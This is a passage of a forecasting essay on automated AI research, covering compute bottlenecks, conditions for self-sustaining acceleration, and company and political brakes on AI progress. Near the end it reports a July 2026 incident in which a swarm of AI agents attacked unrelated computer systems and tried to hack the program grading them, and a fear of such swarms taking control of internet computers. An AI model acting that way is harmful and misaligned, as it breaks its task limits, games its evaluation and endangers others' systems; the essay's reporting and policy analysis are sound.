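The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Outsiders don't know how much compute each company used for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This keeps the number of large experiments constant across companies and years, even though they wanted to measure the effect of that number, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. Their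 staff numbers also include people in sales and operations, and much of their pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites.

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried. For DeepMind alone, which has the best pay data, the two estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. But the higher estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. An elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, though at 0.89 the ceiling would be very high. None of the companies in the data had large numbers of AI systems doing research, so any forecast based on the data extends the pattern far beyond what those companies had tried.

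The study is most useful for pointing out that the elasticity depends on how large experiments have to be. The higher estimate is closer to the truth if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the lower one is closer if they have to test ideas near full size.

Tadepalli argues from more recent evidence that compute still matters a great deal. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but experimental compute is a separate input, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Using a model in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, he concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below half, not 80%.

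If labour and compute grew at the same rate, labour would account for 55% of the 80% speedup, or 44%. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.4 times as fast, rather than the AI Futures Project's 1.7. Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that the company probably increased its research compute. If he is right, further gains from AI will also require more chips.

### Ways around a shortage

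In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) accept that limited compute would slow automated research. They think research could keep accelerating anyway, mainly because better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the compute needed to run a leading image-recognition system at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18. If AI researchers halve the compute an experiment needs, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

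Whitfill and Wu assume that a better method improves the final model as much as it improves the experiments, which undermines this reply. Suppose a company has enough compute for ten test runs, each a tenth of the size of its latest model, and then finds a method that halves the compute needed for training. It can now run twenty tests of the old size. But if it also uses the method to train a model that is effectively twice as large, each of those tests is only a twentieth of the new model's size. The company can still run only ten tests at a tenth of the new size.

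The workaround therefore depends on whether researchers can still learn enough as their tests shrink relative to the final model. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size run. As long as that ratio stays the same, it doesn't change the elasticity. But AIs doing the research might become better than people at predicting large results from small tests, which would have the same effect as giving them more chips. They could also save compute by designing experiments more carefully and rejecting bad ideas before testing them.

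Training time is a separate obstacle. If a leading model takes three months to train, a company can train at most four generations in a year, however good its researchers are. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient training could shorten the runs. If each generation of AI finds methods that halve the compute needed to train the next, the runs could take 3 months, then 1.5, then 0.75, and any number of them would fit into six months.

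That calculation puts the entire gain into faster training and none into larger models. If a company used half of each gain for speed and half for size, each run would take about 71% as long as the one before, and the whole series would take just over ten months. Training time is therefore likely to add months rather than years to the delay, provided that efficiency keeps doubling.

Some improvements don't need a long training run. Eth and Davidson count scaffolding, the software around a model, as part of AI progress. Scaffolding lets the model use tools or divide a problem among several copies of itself, and a company can change it without retraining the model.

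### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments would be a poor substitute for large ones if they missed the best ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) provides some evidence that small experiments may do so. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from.

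The researchers began with a small modern model, replaced its improvements with older methods one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. At this scale, the improvements they tested produced less than a tenfold gain in total. Other improvements, taken from published research, contributed less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than a hundredfold, which leaves well over 99% of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

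Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain came from methods that help large models more than small ones. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017 to replace an older design called the LSTM. When they trained both designs at several sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend continued up to the compute levels of 2023, the advantage would be 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data would add a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, much closer to the earlier estimate.

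If this is right, researchers with a fixed supply of chips can't get the full benefit of a method that works best at large scale. They may never discover it, because it looks like a minor improvement in small tests. Some methods could even make small models worse and large ones better. Past progress would also be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve on fixed hardware, since much of it came from applying known methods with increasing amounts of compute.

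However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with model size by comparing tiny models of several sizes and following the trend. The largest had only 29 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. AI researchers could test new ideas the same way for far less than the cost of a full-size test. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won. A researcher with a thousand untested ideas would have to run such a comparison for each, and some advantages may start to appear only at sizes too expensive to test routinely.

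The 352-fold figure also comes from extending a trend far beyond the models trained for the paper, so a small error in the trend would change the figure a lot. The paper includes no tests of its own on improvements in training data, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which have driven much of the progress since 2023. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards, has fallen 700-fold, which suggests that gains at small scale may have been larger recently. If gains depend on scale, small tests probably can't replace all large ones, but that is only weak evidence that research on fixed hardware would stop.

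### Research that can't run in parallel

Even with unlimited chips, a company couldn't do all its research at once. In a report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares research with ordinary production. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. But two research teams that do the same work make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

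Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. If an idea needs five rounds of testing and each round takes a week, the testing takes five weeks whether ten AIs or ten million are working on it. More chips let a company test more ideas at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each series of tests.

Coordination is the other limit, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the promising ideas, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with the physicist Niels Bohr.

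AIs do have large advantages over people here. A new copy starts with the same knowledge as the others, and it can read their code and experiment records without months of training. Trammell expects these advantages to allow a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. After that, progress would depend on how quickly companies improve what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers work at the same time. Anthropic's teams of AI agents are an early example.

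He describes three possible outcomes. If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of AI research labour grows, they don't slow progress. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than AI technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If they improve more slowly than AI technology, automation may raise the pace of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

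Nobody has measured which of these is most likely. Trammell proposes giving groups of AI agents of different sizes the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much further the larger groups get in a fixed time. Until someone publishes such a test, a forecaster has no good basis for adding a particular number of months. The limit also matters less for when AI could first replace human researchers than for what happens afterwards, because the number of AI researchers would grow fastest then.

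### Competition for the same chips

AI companies use similar chips for research and for serving customers. Soft AGI would greatly increase what customers are willing to pay, and a chip running an AI accountant can't test a research idea at the same time. Office automation could therefore slow AI research just when AI is becoming good enough to do it.

Growth in the supply of chips limits how long such a delay could last. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. Suppose a company's supply grows at that rate, and it halves the share it uses for experiments. After seven months it has as many chips for experiments as it had before the cut, and it stays seven months behind where it would have been. Research also depends on labour, so the delay to research would be shorter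 than seven months.

Revenue has the opposite effect. By the same reasoning, if sales to offices let the company double its experimental compute, they would bring research forward by up to seven months. AI companies' revenue has been growing fast enough to make a difference. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year when he wrote in 2026. OpenAI's growth had reportedly stalled by late November, so this pace may not last.

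New revenue matters more now because the companies that build data centres are running short of their own cash to fund them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations by the end of the year. To keep expanding at that rate, they have to borrow, sell shares or earn more. AI that could do most office work would give lenders and investors a strong reason to fund the next data centres.

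But AI companies can't immediately turn extra revenue into more chips. If they all have more to spend at the same time, they will mostly bid up the price of the existing supply until manufacturers expand. Customers can start using a new model within days, while a new data centre takes much longer to build. Competition for chips is therefore likely to lengthen a positive gap that would otherwise last only a few months. If the gap would otherwise last several years, companies have time to turn the extra revenue into chips, and office automation is more likely to shorten the gap.

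If a company expected automated research to be worth far more than office subscriptions, it would protect its research by limiting sales or raising prices instead of moving chips away from experiments. High prices would delay soft AGI, because AI would take longer to become as cheap as people. In that case, a shortage of chips could shorten a positive gap or even make it negative.

### Turning the findings into months

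Compute limits that take effect before AI reaches either threshold slow its progress towards both, so they change the gap only a little. Limits that take effect between the two thresholds change it most. To estimate their effect when soft AGI comes first, we can start with the progress AI still needs to reach the RSI threshold, measured in months at the pace of progress when soft AGI arrives.

Suppose the answer is twelve months, and that AI then increases research labour tenfold while experimental compute stays the same. Suppose also, as in the earlier calculation of Anthropic's pace, that methods and training compute each provide half of all progress, and that training compute keeps growing as before. If experimental compute also rose tenfold, methods would improve ten times as fast. Overall progress would then be 5.5 times as fast, the average of 10 and 1, so twelve months of progress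 would take 2.2 months. The table shows how much longer it would take with fixed experimental compute and equal weights.

| Elasticity | Improvement of methods | Overall pace | Time for 12 months of progress | Delay from limited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times as fast | 2.7 times as fast | 4.5 months | 2.3 months |
| 1 | 3.2 times as fast | 2.1 times as fast | 5.8 months | 3.6 months |
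| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast | 8.5 months | 6.3 months |
| 0 | No faster | No faster | 12 months | 9.8 months |

The delay is proportional to the progress that remains, so if three months of progress remained instead of a year, the delay would be a quarter as long. The calculation leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, which would lengthen the delay in every row.

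An elasticity of zero is hard to believe, because it would mean that no amount of extra thought could make experiments more useful. A delay of two to six months for each year of remaining progress is more reasonable. The best guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is that staff working four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. The method used in the table gives 1.5 for an elasticity of 1 and 1.6 for an elasticity of 2, so this rough check points to a delay in the lower part of that range.

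A larger supply of chips reduces the delay most when labour is a poor substitute for them. Doubling experimental compute at the start would cut the delay from 6.3 months to about 3.4 at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but by only about half a month at an elasticity of 2. The delay would be longer if serving customers took chips away from research.

Training time adds up to three months to the estimated delay if the last improvements before the threshold require a completely new model. It adds little or nothing if the company can make those improvements to an existing model through further training or better scaffolding.

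The range would be too narrow if the supply of chips grew more slowly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model a world in which better methods depend only on experimental compute. In their model, the length of task that AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, a year of progress would take two years. This is best treated as a pessimistic limit, because they assume rather than show that extra research labour can't speed up the work.

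For the next year, the best evidence is METR's tentative finding that no significant bottlenecks would prevent further progress at Anthropic. This is compatible with most of the delays in the table, because even at an elasticity of 0.5, progress becomes 1.4 times as fast. Researchers could be moving quickly and still move much faster with more chips. The finding is a reason to give little weight to the longest delays until about October 2027, but not to assume there will be no delay. If both thresholds are reached before then, a sensible range is two to four months per year of remaining progress, plus any time for a final training run. For later dates, which METR's finding doesn't cover, the full range of two to six months is more appropriate, with some chance of a longer delay.

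## Testing whether automated research would keep speeding itself up

Computers help engineers design better computers, yet chips have become steadily harder to improve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. AI research could also become harder. A laboratory might replace all its researchers with AI, progress quickly for a while, and then slow down because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

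### The condition

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question to three numbers. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × research response × capability response > 1

The *return to research* measures how much methods improve when a laboratory puts in more effort, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Effort combines people, AI researchers and experimental compute. If the return is 1, effort has to double each time methods become twice as efficient to keep progress at the same pace. If the return is 2, effort has to increase by a factor of only 1.4.

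The *research response* measures how much a more capable AI adds to that effort, and the *capability response* measures how much more capable AI becomes when methods improve. Multiplying the three numbers shows how strongly one improvement contributes to the next, as better methods lead to better AI and better AI leads to more research. If the result is above 1, the next improvement comes sooner than the last. The calculation holds human staff and compute constant, because their growth could otherwise produce an acceleration that had little to do with AI.

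### Where the loop stood in mid-2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research from the years before AI did much of the research itself. Better methods made training about three times as efficient each year, while research staff and experimental compute also roughly tripled each year. Since progress was steady and efficiency grew at the same rate as research effort, the return was about 1.

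The capability response comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows 2.7-fold (a factor of *e*). If more efficient methods raise the score as much as the same proportional increase in compute, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and adding one point requires about a 15% improvement in efficiency (1 ÷ 6.5).

If the return is 1, research effort must also rise by 15% to keep the pace steady after such an improvement. The condition therefore holds if one extra ECI point raises research productivity by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than 15%.

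The actual gain was probably smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and by April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is 9% per point, compounded (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). The product of the three numbers is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or roughly 0.6. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the uplift would have needed to be more than ninefold.

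Even 9% is probably too high. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. And if labour and experimental compute matter equally, a fourfold uplift in labour only doubles total research effort, which lowers the figure to about 4% per point.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast methods were improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold improvement a year. The table shows what these estimates imply for the threshold if research effort tripled each year.

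| Yearly gain in the efficiency of methods | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models only) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3 times (the main calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times (every stage of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

The highest estimate puts the threshold at 7%. If both that estimate and the 9% are right, progress was already sustaining its own acceleration. But that estimate is more recent, and effort has probably been growing faster than threefold since laboratories began running large numbers of coding agents. Faster growth in effort lowers the return and raises the threshold again.

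The estimate for small models matters because the condition assumes fixed compute, and Gundlach and colleagues found that many methods help mainly at large scale. One reason not to rely on this estimate too heavily, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers expected more compute every year, so they had little incentive to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount. Automated researchers with no new chips might look for such methods and find more of them.

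Cunningham and colleagues expect the research response to keep rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 made researchers much more productive, whereas the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 hardly helped them. Chan and colleagues argue that this should continue because each further improvement speeds up a larger share of the work as AI takes over more research tasks. They also write that current gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it. That claim is based on the same calibration, so it isn't a second piece of evidence.

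### What METR's later evidence changes

The uplift of 12 that Anthropic staff reported in October 2026 may not be enough. It exceeds the little over 9 that a 16-point gain requires, but the internal model they were using is more capable than Claude Opus 4.8. If that model scores 25 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an uplift of 12 is only about 10% per point.

The condition depends on what the next point adds, and an average over almost two years could hide a recent rise. The figure of 12 was double the staff's figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That is 15% per point if the two models are five points apart, but they are probably further apart. Genewein and colleagues estimate that more compute and better methods together have had the same effect as multiplying compute by ten each year, which is 15 ECI points using the 6.5 figure. At twice that pace, Anthropic would gain ten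 points in four months, and a doubling over ten points is 7% per point.

This is a rough calculation from informal polls, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic has passed the main threshold. METR's central finding, that progress has doubled in speed, doesn't show this either, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing and the threshold concerns what would happen if that growth stopped. A single large jump in AI's usefulness could also double the pace of progress without causing it to speed up any further.

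METR's findings make a stronger feedback loop more likely. Zvi notes that METR observed no strong diminishing returns, and ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that METR thinks the pace could accelerate further by default. A given improvement in models therefore probably sped up research more in late 2026 than in the spring, but still too little for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Anthropic could test this by giving randomly chosen teams a newer model while others kept the old one, then comparing how much each group's research improved.

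### What full automation would change

People still lead the research in the laboratories this calibration describes. Once AI could do all of it, a laboratory could use every gain in efficiency to run more AI researchers on the same chips. If labour were the only limit on research, doubling efficiency would then double research effort, and research would keep speeding itself up only if the return to research is above 1.

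Chan and colleagues make this calculation using estimates of the return for three fields of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, these estimates imply that each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The estimates are very uncertain. For one of the three fields, the 90% interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. The averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that the pace less than doubles, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace and the return stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would take about two years.

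Compute is a more serious problem. If experimental compute accounts for half of research effort and doesn't grow, doubling the AI workforce multiplies effort by only 1.4. For research to keep speeding itself up, the return would then have to exceed 2, which is higher than all three central estimates. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates come from years of rapid growth in compute, which probably makes the return look too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make it look too low. The calculation also counts a better AI researcher as several ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

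With a return between 1 and 2 and an uncertain penalty for limited compute, fully automated research might or might not keep speeding itself up. A forecaster has no good reason to give either outcome less than about a one-in-three chance.

### Growth spurts

Progress could also speed up for a while and then stop speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that run a model's basic calculations on a chip. AI is good at improving these, but if a laboratory's kernels already use 50% of what its chips can do, perfect kernels would only double efficiency. Five successive 15% improvements would use up that gain, which is worth about 4.5 ECI points.

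A spurt can also end because the work that AI can't improve comes to use most of the resources. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, 60 for steps that AI can make more efficient and 40 for steps that it can't. If AI cuts the compute for its steps tenfold, the total falls to 46 and efficiency more than doubles. Another tenfold cut brings the total only to 40.6, a further efficiency gain of 13%. So a forecaster who sees the condition hold for six months can't assume that it will hold for the next six.

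Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the AI to a robot picking apples. The robot is cheap and fast but can reach only the lower branches, while people can eventually reach the whole tree. The share of apples still on the tree is

λ × e^(−aA − hH) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hH)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, A and H are the amounts spent on AI and people, and a and h are the rates at which each finds apples for a given amount of money.

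Suppose AI can find only half of all possible improvements, but finds them ten times as fast as people do for the same money (λ = 0.5, a = 1 and h = 0.1, with spending in millions of dollars). After $3 million of spending, AI working alone has found 48% of all improvements, compared with 26% for people working alone. After $7 million, each has found 50%. After $20 million, people have found 86%, while AI is still at 50%.

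Most models of AI research assume that AI makes researchers permanently faster or adds more researchers of the same kind. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI produces a single jump, and people then find the remaining improvements at their old rate. The process sustains itself only if there are enough improvements just above the AI's present reach. The improvements one generation finds have to raise the next generation's reach by more than the previous increase.

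The evidence from the first half of 2026 fits this picture quite well. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. One human idea, a new training algorithm called Muon, saved 21%, while two AI contributions saved about 1% each. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because Muon came early, when more improvements remained. But in METR's test on the same problem, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly.

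AI can now solve much harder problems. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-produced proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. But checking a proof takes far fewer resources than checking a new model design, which is why Cunningham and Shetty expect AI to have the most trouble with initial training. They also point out that companies release models so often that a series of separate jumps could look like smooth acceleration.

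### Where other models disagree

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology. Just as a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person, AI progress amplifies itself if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Burtsev defines the reproduction number for AI as the strength of the feedback, multiplied by the share of it that survives testing and reaches the next model, divided by the rate at which research gets harder.

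The three-number condition has no separate term for the surviving share, the fraction of AI output that a laboratory can check and use, but this share could decide whether research keeps speeding itself up. Suppose an improvement could make later research 20% more productive, but the laboratory can check and use only half of what its AI produces. The real gain is then 10%. If research has become 12% harder in the meantime, the reproduction number is 10/12, or 0.83, and the effect fades. If better checking raises the share to 70%, the gain is 14% and the reproduction number rises to 1.17, even though the AI is no more capable.

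Burtsev also shows that laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none passes it alone. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work and gain another 0.3 from the other's discoveries, the number for the pair is 1.1. A study of Anthropic alone, such as METR's, could miss this effect.

In Burtsev's simulations, the strongest feedback shortens the wait for AGI from 24 years to 4.5, and the time from AGI to superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months. These dates can't be used as forecasts, because Burtsev chose the feedback strengths for illustration and set the baseline so that AGI arrives in 2050. The pattern is still informative. Feedback compounds, so it shortens the later stages most. Even feedback too weak to amplify itself brings AGI forward by almost three years.

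Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, disputes the usual economic models' prediction that capability above the threshold becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this prediction follows from the particular formula economists chose, in which any growth faster than exponential has that result. If the rate of progress is instead proportional to capability multiplied by its own logarithm, growth stays faster than exponential forever but capability never becomes infinite. Reaching infinite capability at a finite date also requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero, so any fixed minimum rules it out, however large each improvement is. Automated research could therefore keep speeding itself up without an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense.

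Genewein and colleagues are the least worried about ideas getting harder to find, which they think may slow progress only slightly. In their comparison, effective compute grows tenfold a year, so after about 15 months a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money, an increase that took the chip industry decades. This is too generous, because the tenfold figure includes better chips and larger budgets. If methods alone improve threefold a year, the same increase takes more than two and a half years. A much larger workforce would also use up the easy ideas much sooner. Genewein and colleagues are more concerned that laboratories may be unable to evaluate superhuman AI quickly enough to keep improving it, which is close to Burtsev's point about checking.

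Most of these disagreements could be settled with data that laboratories already have or could collect.

| Model | Progress keeps accelerating if | Measurement that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | The three numbers multiply to more than 1 | Research output with a newer and an older model |
| Chan and colleagues | The return to research is above 1 after full automation | Yearly growth in research inputs and in the efficiency of methods |
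| Cunningham and Shetty | Many improvements lie just beyond AI's present reach | Gains when a new model works on code that the previous one has already optimised |
| Burtsev | Usable feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research | Share of AI's research results that reach the next model |

### If AI automates research but the condition fails

If automated research failed to keep speeding itself up, a forecaster who dates RSI by the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone would not need to change that date, since AI would still have taken over the research. But later progress would be slower. If AI mastered research before ordinary office work, it would then take longer to reach soft AGI, so the negative gap would last longer.

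How much longer depends on how far AI still has to go. In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and compute stays constant. Three doublings add about 13 ECI points, somewhat less than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Time for each doubling of efficiency | Three doublings | Nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 24% shorter than the last (condition holds) | 10.5 months | 17 months |
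| Same as the last | 13.5 months | 41 months |
| 15% longer than the last (condition fails) | 16 months | 75 months |

If the condition fails, three doublings take about five months longer than in the most favourable case, and nine take almost five years longer. The two thresholds are probably close together, so the condition affects the gap between them much less than it affects the time to superintelligence. Growth in compute and the initial jump in research labour when AI took over research would both shorten all of these times.

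The result is very different if RSI means self-sustaining acceleration. Soft AGI would then almost certainly come first, and the gap would last until AI research could sustain its own acceleration, which might never happen. In the meantime, AI could run both offices and laboratories while progress continued only as fast as companies could add chips.

Office automation might end such a gap, because the fuller version of Cunningham and colleagues' model adds the effect of extra revenue to that of better methods. If better methods alone bring the total to 0.8, revenue has to contribute just over 0.2 to bring it above 1. Soft AGI could generate enough revenue to do that, but only after companies had used the money to get more chips.

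## Estimating the delay from safeguards and politics

Companies and governments can also slow AI down on purpose, and the effect on the gap depends on what they restrict. Restricting the release of a new model keeps it from employers, but its developer may still use it for research. Restricting the training of models, or their use inside the company, slows the research.

Outside companies had to wait for Anthropic's Mythos model while Anthropic's own researchers could already use it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. But in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the policy analyst Dave Kasten points out that Anthropic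 had deployed Mythos internally about a month before the US government knew of it.

### How a brake can shorten or lengthen the gap

Suppose a laboratory builds a model in January 2028 that could replace most office workers, and is on course to reach the SAR threshold in April, so the gap is three months. If a regulator keeps the January model off the market for four months, employers can't buy it until May, a month after AI becomes able to take over the laboratory's research. Measured by what employers can buy, the gap is minus one month. If the regulator instead lets employers buy the model immediately but slows the research by four months, AI reaches the SAR threshold in August and the gap grows to seven months.

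The reversal disappears if the forecaster dates soft AGI by what AI can do, because the model existed in January whether or not anyone could buy it. Both dates are reasonable, but the forecaster has to use one consistently. The date when people could buy the model is more useful for anyone interested in jobs.

Holding back a release can speed up research a little by freeing chips for experiments, at least until the lost revenue begins to matter.

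A delay in training, like a shortage of compute, hardly changes the gap if it comes well before AI reaches either threshold. The delay lengthens the gap if existing models can already replace most office workers, or could with better scaffolding, while automated research still requires the next model.

### What the laboratories' own rules require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a threshold for automated research (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company would meet it by having a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is close to the SAR threshold. It would also meet it by making two years' worth of progress in one year, if AI was plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration was likely.

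On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The announcement is therefore evidence that Anthropic expects AI to speed up its research a great deal, but not that AI can do the research alone.

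Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop training. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. Zinner describes plans to record all critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test models more systematically for misaligned aims. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

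An earlier, much stricter version of Anthropic's policy required the company to stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped that pledge partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors pressed ahead. A forecaster should therefore add delay only for the particular steps Anthropic takes in response to reaching the threshold, not a fixed delay for reaching it.

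A slowdown triggered by measured acceleration may also come too late. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

OpenAI set a higher bar in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A model counts as "High" for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It counts as "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for months. OpenAI committed to halting development at the Critical level until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

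As written, this rule is a much stronger brake than Anthropic's, but OpenAI would apply it only once AI had reached or passed the SAR threshold, so it could delay self-sustaining acceleration without delaying automated research. OpenAI could also weaken the rule before then, as Anthropic did with its own.

### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (12 September 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the program grading them. The incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take control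 of computers across the whole internet.

He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then agree on limits to the pace of progress within democratic countries, and eventually include countries such as China. He didn't ask them to stop training, but he thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* lists several rivals among the supporters, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed independent evaluators but didn't want a few companies to control the technology.

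The opponents included people with more power to prevent a slowdown. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), his adviser David Sacks argued that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he really believed AI could end humanity, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the laboratories to police themselves without forming a cartel. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

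On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

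Companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. An Anthropic manager told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing".

Anthropic took more substantial steps on its own, which Amodei (2026) described on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It also began waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety research is exempt. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior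 technical leaders, to safety and security work.

Outsiders can't easily check these steps. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but an estimate should count it only once.

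### How long such delays have lasted

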